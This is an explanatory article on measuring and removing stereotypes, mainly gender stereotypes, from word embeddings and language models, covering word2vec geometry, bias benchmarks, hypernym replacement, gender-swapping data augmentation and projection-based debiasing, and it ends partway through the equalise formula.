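# Removing stereotypes from learned representations

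## What a stereotype in a learned representation is

Machine-learning models for language turn each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, and do all their later computing on these vectors. The vector for a word, a text or an image is called its representation, or embedding. The model learns the numbers from large amounts of text, and along with grammar and word meaning it learns associations that recur in the text, such as the link between nursing and women. Since about 2016, researchers have built methods for removing such associations. This is hard because the numbers that encode a stereotype often also encode information the model needs, such as the fact that a queen is a woman.

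### How words become vectors

Word2vec, a method that Google researchers published in 2013, shows the principle in a simple form. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe a version called Skip-gram. A program passes through a body of text word by word. At each word it uses that word's vector to predict the words a few places to either side, then nudges the numbers so that the prediction would have been a little better. The probability of a neighbour follows the rule

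p(neighbour | word) ∝ exp(u_neighbour · v_word)

where v is the vector of the word in hand and u is a second vector that every word has for its role as a neighbour. The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A large inner product means a likely neighbour. "Coffee" and "tea" have much the same neighbours, so training moves their vectors close together.

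The differences between vectors turn out to carry meaning too. Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "Madrid", subtracted "Spain", added "France", and found that the nearest word was "Paris". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer an explanation. Suppose each word is a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not, and suppose each attribute influences independently which words turn up nearby. Let P(i, j) be the chance that words i and j occur together, and P(i) and P(j) the frequency of each alone. Then

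log [P(i, j) / P(i)P(j)] = a sum with one term for each attribute

and vectors built from these logarithms shift by a fixed amount whenever one attribute flips, whatever the others are. The step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". In the model this holds exactly, and in text from Wikipedia it holds roughly. It even survives when researchers delete the co-occurrences of the very pairs that illustrate it, because the pattern also lies in the company those words keep with the rest of the vocabulary.

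This procedure does not separate what a word means from what people habitually write around it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) note in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* that if "mother" and "nurse" often occur together, their vectors grow more alike. Simple counting would miss much of this. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse" because writers tend not to mention the gender they expect, so a naive count would make nursing look like a male trade. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female" because it reflects the whole range of contexts in which the word appears.

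### The direction from "he" to "she"

A vector of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and a vector of 300 numbers is a point in a space of 300 dimensions. Subtracting one point from another gives an arrow with a direction. Take an invented case in two dimensions, with "she" at (0.6, 0.8) and "he" at (−0.6, 0.8). The difference "she" minus "he" is (1.2, 0), an arrow along the first axis. To find how far any word w leans along it, one computes the projection

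lean(w) = w · (she − he) / ‖she − he‖

where the double bars stand for the length of the arrow. A word at (0.3, 0.95) has a lean of 0.3 towards "she", and a word at (0, 1) has none.

The same group applied this to real vectors in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). They took a widely used set that Google had trained on news articles, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases, and projected the names of occupations onto "she" minus "he". "Homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper", "protege" and "philosopher" were at the male end. They then asked ten crowd workers in the United States to judge whether each occupation was stereotypically female, male or neutral. The judgements agreed moderately with the projections (a rank correlation of 0.51). A second set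 of vectors, which a different algorithm had learned from web pages, ordered the occupations in nearly the same way (a rank correlation of 0.81), so the leanings were not specific to one news archive.

The group also searched for analogies, which were pairs of words that lie fairly close together and whose difference runs parallel to "she" minus "he". At least half of the ten crowd workers judged 29 of the 150 best pairs to be stereotyped, among them sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and 72 to be appropriate, among them queen–king and sister–brother. In the group's shorter paper of the same year, which covered the top 1,000 pairs, 21 percent of judgements were "stereotyped" and 32 percent "nonsensical".

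The famous analogy in the title of the longer paper should be treated with some caution. It came from the older method, which starts from "computer programmer", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and takes the nearest word. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the usual software never returns a word that was already in the question. Without that restriction, the answer changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer", and the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what" changed from "nurse" to "doctor". The restriction also raises accuracy on ordinary analogies. Without it, accuracy on a standard test set fell from 74 to 21 percent, mostly because the method gave answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". The search for pairs has a related limit, since doctor–doctor has no difference between its words and can never score. The figure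 of 29 in 150 therefore describes only the pairs the search found, and cannot show how often the vectors would favour a stereotype over a neutral answer. Nissim and colleagues still hold that word vectors encode human biases, but they think analogies are a poor way to show it. The projections are better evidence because they do not depend on the restriction.

### Stereotype and factual gender

"Receptionist" and "queen" are both associated with "she", but only "queen" is female by definition. Gender that is part of a word's meaning, as in "queen", "waitress" or "brother", is factual gender. A stereotype is an association between a social group and a trait or role that the meaning of the words does not require, such as the one between women and receptionists. The methods that follow all depend on this distinction, because a method that removed both kinds of association would leave a model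 unable to tell a queen from a king.

Whether an association counts as a stereotype here depends on what the word means, not on whether the association matches the statistics. About 87 percent of nurses in the United States are women, but a "nurse" vector that leans female still counts as a stereotype because the word's meaning does not include gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that some applications might find such associations useful, but recommended neutrality as the default because a system that acts on them can widen the gap it learned from.

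Somebody also has to decide which words are gender-specific and which are gender-neutral. The group started with 26,377 common words, picked out those whose dictionary definitions mention terms such as "female" or "brother", and reviewed the result by hand to reach a list of 218 gender-specific words. They called the choice partly subjective. "Beard" and "rabbi" are hard to classify, for example, because some women have beards and some Jewish congregations have female rabbis. "Nursing" is neutral as a profession but not when it means breastfeeding.

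Gender by definition and gender by stereotype are hard to separate geometrically. Crowd workers listed words gendered by definition, such as "menswear", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". A crude rule based only on whether a word lies closer to "she" or to "he" assigned the expected gender to 92 percent of the first list and 89 percent of the second. The she-he axis therefore captures both kinds of gender about equally well, and the side a word falls on is little help in telling which kind it has. The distinction does exist elsewhere in the vectors, since a classifier that used all 300 numbers separated gender-specific from neutral words with about 95 percent accuracy when both classes counted equally.

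Gender can also link two neutral words to each other. "Receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", and by the group's measure the gender direction accounts for 67 percent of its similarity to "softball".

### Probes, and the gap between representation and behaviour

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector. Current language models compute a new vector for each word in its context at each of many successive layers, and projecting onto "she" minus "he" is only one of several ways to examine them. Some of word2vec's geometry does carry over. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, predicted from co-occurrence alone how the vectors for words like "bird", "animal" and "organism" should be arranged. They found this arrangement both in word2vec and in the output vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a small Google language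 model, but they did not study gender.

The most common tool for newer models is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept, such as gender, from representations. They collect vectors with known labels, fit the classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, did this for a model that answers questions about images. With 200 pictures of people whose gender was visible, a probe on an early layer was 97 percent accurate. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. To establish that, researchers need to intervene on the vectors or examine what the model does.

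A model's internal representations and its answers can associate an occupation with different genders. Marin-Llobet and colleagues showed four vision-language models pictures of faceless workers in 15 occupations. When asked to describe the scene, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess the worker's gender, all four called hairdressers male in 88 to 97 percent of pictures, although 92 percent of American hairdressers are women. The researchers also compared the internal vectors of image patches with the vectors of gendered words. For some occupations, including babysitter, the patches leaned female while the answer was "male", so a test of the answers alone would have missed the female association.

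Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, compared internal representations with answers in three language models. They obtained a direction for expertise by averaging the internal vectors for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences by self-declared beginners. Then they appended remarks like "For reference, I'm a woman" to work-related questions, and recorded both the projection onto that direction and the reading level of the answer. The projection varied with demographic details more than the reading level did, and the reading level hardly responded to race or gender. It is unclear how firmly the results show that race and gender shift the projection, because the paper's text describes such shifts but the caption to the same results reports no significant differences. The effect of income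 status is clearer, and it changed the answers too. Manipulating the direction also changed behaviour. In a simulated hiring task, adding it to the vectors of Gemma-2-2B raised the share of candidates hired from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8 percent.

### Four tests that recur

Much of the later evidence comes from four public data sets, whose results do not always agree. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two people by occupation. A system must decide which of the two a "he" or "she" refers to. Systems of the time scored on average 21.1 points higher on F1, an accuracy measure out of 100, when the right answer fitted the stereotype.

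The Bias in Bios dataset contains 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations, and the task is to predict each person's occupation from the text. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) measures bias by the true-positive-rate gap, which is the share of women in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it minus the same share for men.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) gives a model three possible completions for a context about gender, profession, race or religion: one stereotyped, one anti-stereotyped and one unrelated. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the stereotyped completion above the anti-stereotyped one, so the ideal score is 50. The unrelated completion tests whether the model still handles language sensibly.

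*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including race and disability. The ideal score is again 50 percent, and three then widely used models scored between 60.5 and 67.0.

### Two kinds of harm, and three tasks

These tests measure more than one kind of harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines representational harm as portraying or referring to people in a negative, stereotyped or unfair way because of their identity, and allocational harm as distributing resources, opportunities or services inequitably. A text that assumes every nurse is a woman does representational harm, even if nobody loses a job over it. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) takes the distinction from a 2017 framework by Crawford. *Taxonomizing Representational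 Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) treats representational harms as the effects of a system's outputs on the world. On that account, a skewed vector that never influences an output is only a possible cause of harm.

The first kind can lead to the second, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found when they tested occupation classifiers on biographies. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in their test data. One classifier, which represented each biography by the words it contained, recognised 71 percent of the male surgeons but only 54.5 percent of the female ones, so women made up just 11.6 percent of the surgeons it correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it would draw up a shortlist even more unbalanced than the profession. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Even on a sample with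 equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, classifiers could still predict gender from the remaining text with 65.5 to 68.2 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Repairing such a system requires finding the cause of the association, which may be particular words in the input, a part of the network, or documents in the training data. Current language models first learn from large amounts of text in a stage called pre-training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points to openly stereotyped language, subtler bias in wording, and filters that skew which texts are included as sources of stereotypes at this stage. Post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, can add to the problem by making the model's portrayal of a group less varied.

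The next task is to remove the association, and the last is to keep everything else. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted "nurse" to be equally far from "he" and "she" while "father" stayed associated with "man", so they subtracted the gender direction only from gender-neutral words. In the surgeon example, keeping everything else means that the classifier must still tell a surgeon from a nurse when it can no longer use gender as a clue.

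## Replacing stereotyped words with more general ones

One way to stop a classifier from acting on a stereotype is to replace stereotyped words in its training text with more general ones. If "woman" becomes "person" throughout the text, the classifier can't learn to connect women with kitchens. But it also loses every legitimate use of the word, so the results depend heavily on which words one replaces and how general the replacements are.

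Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019) developed this approach in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*. A hate-speech classifier labels a comment or tweet as hateful or neutral. People who post abuse often name the group they are attacking, so words like "Muslim" and "gay" appear in many of the hateful examples. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the words themselves as signs of hate and flag a harmless sentence such as "I am a gay man". The researchers used about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and about 24,000 tweets. Their method first finds the words that mislead the classifier and then replaces them.

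### Finding bias-sensitive words

A word is bias-sensitive if its mere presence pushes a classifier strongly towards one label. One can write a list of such words by hand, but the group also proposed two automatic methods. The simpler one needs only the training data. For each word w it computes

share(w) = df_hateful(w) / df(w)

where df(w) is the number of training texts that contain the word and df_hateful(w) is the number of those that carry the label "hateful". Suppose, as an invented case, that 400 texts contain "Muslim" and 300 of them are hateful. The share is 0.75. If only a tenth of all the texts are hateful, the word is heavily skewed, and a classifier will probably learn to treat it as evidence. The method considers only frequent words, because a rare word that happened to occur in two hateful texts would have a share of 1.

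The other method questions the trained classifier directly. It feeds in a text that consists of the single word w and computes

score(w) = max p(c | w), taken over every class c except the neutral one

where p(c | w) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the word is bias-sensitive. The reasoning is that the one-word text "Muslims" makes no statement about Muslims, so a classifier without a stereotype should call it neutral. Counting shows what a classifier could learn from the data, and the one-word test shows what it did learn. The one-word test can also catch words that are rare in the training data but whose vectors lie close to those of skewed words.

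Because both formulas rely on skewed counts, they cannot distinguish the name of a social group from an insult. Both would flag "idiot" along with "Muslim", since it also occurs mostly in hostile texts, but a classifier is right to treat "idiot" as a sign of hostility. Somebody still has to go through the list, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did when they chose their 218 gender-specific words. Otherwise the next step will remove evidence that the classifier needs.

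### What to put in their place

Badjatiya and colleagues tried several kinds of replacement. A named-entity tag replaces a name with its type, such as "person" or "location". A part-of-speech tag replaces a word with its grammatical class, so "Muslims" becomes "noun". Another method replaces each occurrence of a word with one chosen at random from the words with the nearest vectors, which spreads whatever the classifier learns over several words.

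The option that gives the paper its title uses WordNet, a database of English compiled by lexicographers at Princeton University. WordNet groups synonyms together and links each group to a broader one, its hypernym, forming chains of increasingly broad groups. According to the entry for *word* in HyperDic, an online dictionary based on WordNet, the longest chain in WordNet 3.0 has 19 levels and runs from "rock hind", a fish, to "entity". The researchers replaced each bias-sensitive word with one found between zero and five levels up its chain, where level zero is a synonym from the word's own group.

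The last option is to replace the word's vector with the average of the vectors of similar words. This average need not correspond to any word in the dictionary.

### Going up from "woman"

The result of generalizing "woman" depends on which broader term a program chooses and how many levels it climbs. Vocabulary.com, whose entries follow WordNet's arrangement, gives *woman* two parents, "adult" and "female person", and only "adult" removes gender in one step. At level 2 both lead to "person", which HyperDic lists as the next broader term for *female*. Above "person" the chain divides again. One branch continues through "organism", "living thing" and "whole", and the other through "causal agent" and "physical entity" to "entity". At level 2, "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the person cleaned the kitchen", which keeps most of its meaning. At level 3, the first branch gives "the organism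 cleaned the kitchen", which keeps less of it.

The program must also choose the right sense of the word. Vocabulary.com lists four senses of "woman". One has the parent "social class", and another, as in "I have a woman who comes in four hours a day", has the parent "cleaner". A program that picked the "cleaner" sense would replace a neutral mention of a woman with a stereotype. At level 0, a synonym can be worse than the original word. In one replacement that Badjatiya and colleagues list, a slur takes the place of "queer".

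Words for women in particular jobs raise a further difficulty, because their parent is often the word for a man in that job. The parent of "actress" is "actor", and the parent of "waitress" is "waiter" or "server". These parents are neutral as defined in HyperDic, where an actor is "a theatrical performer", and in Visual Thesaurus' entry for *waitress*, where a waiter or server is a person whose occupation is to serve at table. Dictionary.com's usage note on *actress* also calls "actor" the modern gender-neutral form, and the American Heritage Dictionary's entry for *waiter* lists both "waiter" and "server" among the neutral alternatives to "waitress".

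"Actor" can mean a performer of any gender or specifically a man. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu et al., 2018) uses the male sense, listing actor–actress as a gendered pair alongside king–queen. A static word vector blends both senses, so replacing "actress" with "actor" produces a sentence that is neutral by the dictionary, but the word's vector may still lean male. Replacing "waiter" with "server" avoids the male sense, but the vector for "server" also includes its computing sense.

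### What happened to the bias

To test whether replacement reduced bias, the group used Wiki Madlibs, a set of artificial sentences made from templates. The same template appears with many different identity words, so a fair classifier should handle the sentences about each group equally well. The measure builds on the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The bias measure is

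summed gap = Σ_t |AUC − AUC_t|

where AUC_t is the AUC for sentences with the identity word t and the sum runs over all the identity words. A summed gap of 0 would mean that the classifier did equally well for every group.

| Replacement | Summed AUC gap | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.785 | |
| WordNet, level 0 | 2.781 | −0.1% |
| WordNet, level 1 | 2.530 | −9% |
| WordNet, level 2 | 1.634 | −41% |
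| WordNet, level 3 | 2.068 | −26% |
| WordNet, level 4 | 2.390 | −14% |
| WordNet, level 5 | 1.992 | −28% |
| Averaged vector | 0.629 | −77% |

Every replacement narrowed the gap, though only negligibly at level 0, and the classifiers remained about as accurate as before at detecting hate speech. This suggests that they had relied on the names of groups more than they needed to.

In their introduction, Badjatiya and colleagues claim that more generalisation brings a proportional reduction in bias, but these figures do not support that. On this test, the gap shrinks up to level 2, widens at levels 3 and 4, and shrinks again at level 5, but remains larger than at level 2. The rank correlation between level and gap is −0.6, so there is some downward tendency, but a random ordering of six values would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in eight.

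One possible reason is that the same number of steps makes some words more general than others. Two steps turn "woman" into "person" but "actress" only into "performer". "Actress" takes four steps to reach "person", and four steps turn "woman" into "living thing" or "physical entity". The replacement can therefore create new differences between groups while it removes old ones. Very general words may also be rare in comments and tweets, so the classifier's training data would contain few examples of them. The group did not test either explanation. A rule that stopped at "person" for every word that denotes a human being would avoid the first problem, and comparing it with the fixed levels would show how much that problem matters.

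### Whether the averaged vector wins by construction

The averaged vector reduced the gap far more than any WordNet level, but part of that result follows from the design. If "woman" and "teenager" receive the same vector, then "I am a woman" and "I am a teenager" are the same input to the classifier, and it must give them the same score. If every identity word in the test had the same vector, and every template appeared with every word, the summed gap would be exactly 0 whatever the classifier had learned.

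Another of the group's measures shows this effect. The classifier scores each listed word on its own, and the measure is the average distance of these scores from their mean. With averaged vectors, the result was 0.0000. Badjatiya and colleagues link this to most of the listed words being nouns, which fits the idea that the replacement had made them nearly or completely identical. A classifier cannot treat words differently if it cannot tell them apart, so the zero is not evidence that it learned anything fairer about the groups.

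The gap of 0.629 on Wiki Madlibs follows less directly from the method, because it is not zero and some differences between identity words evidently survived. Detection accuracy also held up, which is more informative because the method does not guarantee it. A classifier that could no longer distinguish the groups might also have stopped recognising attacks on them. However, the test cannot show whether the classifier still catches abuse that can be recognised only by knowing which group it is about. A sentence can be harmless about accountants and threatening about refugees, and a system that represents both groups by the same average will give both versions the same label.

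Lu and colleagues faced a similar circularity with a different repair. They measured bias by swapping the gendered words in a sentence and recording how the model's score changed. They then trained models on text in which they had made the same swaps. As they acknowledged, one would expect this training to neutralise the bias completely, because the repair uses the same operation as the measure. It was less certain whether the models would still perform well on their main task.

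### Swapping genders instead

Lu and colleagues call their method counterfactual data augmentation. It keeps "woman" and "man" in the text but makes each appear in the same contexts. In the simplest version, a program swaps the words in 124 gendered pairs throughout the training text, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" yields "the man cleaned the kitchen". The model then trains on both the original and the swapped text.

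Suppose that 100 sentences about nurses contain a pronoun, 90 of them "she" and 10 "he". After augmentation there are 200 sentences, 100 with each pronoun. "She" and "he" are also equally frequent overall, so the quantity that word vectors reflect, log [P(i, j) / P(i)P(j)], is the same for nurse–she and nurse–he. Factual gender mostly survives, because "queen" and "king" are also on the list. The swapped copy of "the queen raised her hand" is "the king raised his hand", so "queen" still occurs with "her". Neutral replacement would also have broken the link between nurses and women, but it would have removed factual gender too, by replacing "queen" with "person" or "ruler".

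The method fails when a reference to gender is factual but the word list does not cover it. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) repeats an example from an earlier review, in which swapping gendered words turns "she has hot flashes because of menopause" into "he has hot flashes because of menopause". The survey also notes that the additional data makes training take longer.

Names cause a related problem. Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2019) explain in *It's All in the Name* that simply swapping gendered words would produce a text in which Elizabeth is a king and is referred to as "he". Lu and colleagues avoided this by using information about which words refer to the same person to leave gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person. They also used grammatical information to handle "her", which corresponds to both "him" and "his". "Her teacher was proud of her" should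 become "his teacher was proud of him", and a list of word pairs alone cannot produce both changes.

Leaving named people unchanged misses much of what a text conveys about men and women. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore swapped names too, using United States government records of which names people give to girls and which to boys. They also gave each text a one-in-two chance of being swapped. A swapped text replaces the original instead of being added alongside it, so the data set stays the same size and contains no near-duplicates.

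Zhao and colleagues, who built the WinoBias test, anonymized names before swapping genders. Their training data for pronoun resolution needed balancing because more than 80 percent of the people mentioned with a gendered pronoun or similar word are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* reports that combining augmentation with adjusted word vectors removed the bias on the coreference test with little loss of accuracy.

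The swap need not happen in training. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) describes a version for ELMo, an early model that computes a vector for each word in its context. When a sentence arrives, the program makes a gender-swapped copy, runs both through ELMo and passes on the average of the two results:

r(x) = ½ [E(x) + E(x′)]

where E(x) stands for the vectors of the original sentence and E(x′) for those of the swapped copy. If swapping twice restores the original, r(x) and r(x′) are the same, so whatever system comes next must treat the two sentences alike. This is again a guarantee by construction, but a narrower one than Badjatiya's averages provide. It makes a sentence about a waitress equal to the same sentence about a waiter, and leaves both different from a sentence about a surgeon.

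Researchers have applied the same idea to other kinds of model. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) uses swapped sentences when training a small language model to imitate a larger one. Other researchers have changed the pronouns in a language model's pre-training data.

The published results do not show whether swapping or neutral replacement works better. Badjatiya and colleagues measured AUC gaps in hate-speech detection, while Zhao and colleagues compared accuracy on two kinds of pronoun sentence, so the numbers are not comparable. The choice depends partly on the group. Swapping needs a counterpart for each word, and English has many for men and women. "Muslim" has no single counterpart, and exchanging it for "Christian" would leave any mention of a mosque or imam unchanged. Replacing it with "religious person" avoids the need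 for a counterpart. However, neutral replacement removes information about gender, while swapping lets the model keep using it where the text states it.

### Whether "person" is neutral

Neutral replacement assumes that the general word favours nobody. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) tested this for the most important case, words for people in general. They took word vectors that a standard algorithm had learned from 630 billion words of web text, and collected 30 general words (such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity"), 38 words for women and 36 for men. For each general word they computed the average cosine similarity to the words for women and to the words for men. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, so it reaches 1 when they point the same way.

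Words for people were closer to words for men than to words for women. The difference was 0.017 on the similarity scale, with an effect size of 0.465, which is medium by conventional standards. The familiar association of science with men and the arts with women has a much larger effect size, 1.24. The closeness of words for people to words for men remained when the researchers left out words like "he" and "man", which English has long used for people in general, so that usage does not explain the result. Frequency does not explain it either, because words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in the web text. The same result also appeared in a second set of vectors from a different algorithm and in vectors from biomedical texts.

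The study found a related asymmetry in personality words. Words for women were closer to traits people consider typical of women, such as "compassionate", than to those considered typical of men, such as "brave". Words for men were about equally close to both. The vectors thus associate men with the full range of human traits and women with a narrower set.

Whether a replacement is neutral depends on how it is used as well as on the word itself. "Person" includes everyone by definition, but its vector is somewhat closer to "man". If a program replaces "woman" with "person" and leaves "man" as it is, sentences about women move towards the male side. If it replaces both, a classifier can no longer use those two words to treat men and women differently, wherever the vector for "person" lies. The vector's closeness to "man" still matters when the model generates text, such as a translation that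 must give "the person" a gender.

### Abstract words and general words

A larger study, *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026), suggests the problem may grow as words become more abstract. It compared the concreteness of about 100,000 English words and phrases with their gender association. Volunteers had rated concreteness from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). The researchers measured gender association in 12 models, ranging from word2vec to a recent OpenAI embedding model. They averaged the differences within five word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", to get a male–female direction, then recorded how closely each term aligned with it.

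In all 12 models, the more masculine a term was, the less concrete people found it. The correlation averaged −0.174 and ranged from −0.233 to −0.066. The most feminine tenth of the terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. The pattern also held in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin Chinese and Persian. Google Images results might help explain it, since searches for abstract words returned pictures of people somewhat more often than searches for concrete words, and 67 percent of all the faces were male.

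The study does not show that moving up WordNet makes a text more male. Concreteness measures whether one can perceive a thing with the senses, whereas a hypernym is more general, meaning that it covers more cases. Guilbeault and Desikan themselves draw this distinction, and general words are often not abstract, nor specific words concrete. People rate "animal" as concrete although it is a broad category, and "string theory" as abstract although it is a narrow one. Replacing "woman" with "person" makes the word more general, but the thing it refers to is just as visible. Generality and abstractness are likely to rise together only further up, at terms like "causal agent" and "entity".

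The study's strongest results also don't apply well to the words that replacement methods deal with. For single words, the correlation was negative in 11 of the 12 models but only −0.085 overall, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in concreteness. For phrases, it was much stronger, at −0.252. When the researchers broke the results down by subject and grammatical form, they left out nouns for people, the words that a program would replace to remove a gender stereotype. The analysis therefore largely excludes chains of nouns such as woman–person–organism. Among the remaining words, nouns for physical things leaned slightly female on average, while verbs and adverbs leaned male.

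The study shows that abstract words can still be gendered, which is a reason to measure a replacement word's gender lean before using it. A direct test would take every noun for a person in WordNet, move up the hierarchy one level at a time and record the projection onto the male–female direction at each level. Bailey and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect a shift towards men at "person", but neither study reports how the projection changes from level to level.

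### Stereotypes in the knowledge bases

The databases that supply replacement words contain stereotypes of their own. WordNet, for example, lists "nurse", in the old sense of a nanny, as a type of woman. A program that uses this sense and moves up one level will replace "nurse" with "woman", which makes the gender stereotype explicit. "Homemaker" has a similar problem because WordNet defines it as a wife who manages a household.

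ConceptNet, a larger database, combines WordNet with statements that volunteers contributed online. It lists *actress* as a type of actor, person and female person, so a program can choose a neutral broader term or a gendered one. Its broader terms for *waitress* include "waitperson" but also "female animal", which is biologically true but unsuitable as a replacement.

Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured the problem on a larger scale in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*. They collected statements about 329 groups defined by profession, origin, religion or gender. More than 100,000 came from ConceptNet and about 30,000 from GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken from websites. ConceptNet relates "lawyer" to "dishonest" and gives brainwashing as a use of "church". After hiding the names of the groups, the researchers applied one automatic classifier for sentiment and another for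 regard, meaning how favorably a sentence portrays its subject. The sentiment classifier labeled 4.5 percent of the ConceptNet statements positive or negative, and the regard classifier labeled 3.4 percent. For GenericsKB, the figures were 36.5 and 38.6 percent.

These percentages are rough, because the classifiers agreed with human judges on 61 to 83 percent of statements, depending on the database and the measure, and a positive or negative statement is not always a stereotype. The researchers also found the same kinds of skew in COMeT, a model that learns from ConceptNet to produce new common-sense statements. Retraining COMeT without the polarised statements reduced the skew, but human judges found the new statements to be of lower quality.

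Hypernym replacement is less exposed than this might suggest, because it follows only the links that state what something is a type of. It never follows the link from "lawyer" to "dishonest", for example. Problems arise with entries like "nurse", where the stereotype has become part of the classification itself.

### Genders outside the binary

So far "neutral" has meant neutral between women and men. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) object to that starting point in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*. They cite a survey of 176 articles on gender bias in language technology, which found that over 93 percent treated gender as binary. Drawing on the philosopher Judith Butler, they argue that harm can come from how a model defines gender, as well as from the traits it attaches to each gender.

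The researchers tested 16 language models, including versions of GPT, Llama and Mistral, by measuring the probability of different endings to a sentence. After "The person who has testosterone is", for example, they compared "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary" and other terms. Most models tied "man" and "woman" closely to physical characteristics of sex, and larger models did so more strongly. Some models consistently gave a higher probability to the baseline endings, 47 unrelated nouns for nonhuman things, than to "nonbinary" or "genderqueer". In a second set of sentences, with openings such as "The person who is transgender has", most models associated the terms outside the gender binary with mental illness.

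The comparison with unrelated nouns needs some care because a model gives low probability to any rare word. A word that it splits into several pieces also tends to score lower, since the probabilities multiply. The researchers chose nouns of 9 to 13 letters, which makes the lengths more similar but does not control for frequency. A low score for "genderqueer" may therefore show that the word was rare in the model's training data, which is another form of the problem the researchers criticize. But rarity alone would not explain why the illnesses the models associated with these terms were mental illnesses.

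The criticism also applies to the distinction between stereotype and factual gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated the pairing of "she" with ovarian cancer and "he" with prostate cancer as appropriate and kept it in their vectors. Hafner and colleagues reply that this equates a pronoun with a body, although some people with ovaries use "he". WordNet also defines its gendered words by the body. According to HyperDic, its definition of "female" as a noun for people is "a person who belongs to the sex that can have babies".

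Gender-swapping treats gender as two-way because its list of word pairs has no place for a third term. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) extends the technique by adding training sentences with singular "they", so that a grammar correction system does not treat the pronoun as a mistake. Replacing "woman" and "man" with "person" is more inclusive because "person" also covers nonbinary people. But it can hide a group without improving how the model represents it. And if the program's list contains only "woman" and "man", a sentence about a nonbinary person keeps its gender label while the others lose theirs, so the classifier can still single it out.

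## Removing a concept's direction from the vectors

Researchers can also edit the vectors a model has learned and leave the text unchanged. If gender corresponds to a direction in the vector space, subtracting each vector's component along that direction should remove gender from the vectors. It is hard to find the right direction and to remove as little else as possible. The first widely used method, from 2016, relied on hand-picked word pairs. By 2023, researchers had a formula for the smallest change that hides a concept from every linear probe.

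### Neutralise and equalise

In a 2015 blog post, Schmidt suggested removing gender from word vectors altogether. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed it only from gender-neutral words. Their method starts from ten word pairs, such as she–he, woman–man and Mary–John. No single pair gives a reliable gender direction, because words have other uses. "Man" is also an exclamation, and one can "grandfather" a regulation. The method therefore takes the difference within each pair and computes the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the direction that accounts for the most variation among them. This direction, scaled to length 1, is denoted g.

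The next step, neutralising, applies to every word outside a list of gender-specific ones. It subtracts the word's component along g,

w ← w − (w · g) g

and stretches the result back to length 1. "Nurse" and "receptionist" then have no lean along g at all. A classifier extended the group's list of 218 gender-specific words to 6,449 for the full vocabulary.

The two words in a pair can differ in more than gender. "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and taking g out of "babysit" need not change that. Equalising makes the two words identical except for opposite components along g. If ν is the average of the two vectors, without its own component along g, the new vectors are

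ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g  and  ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

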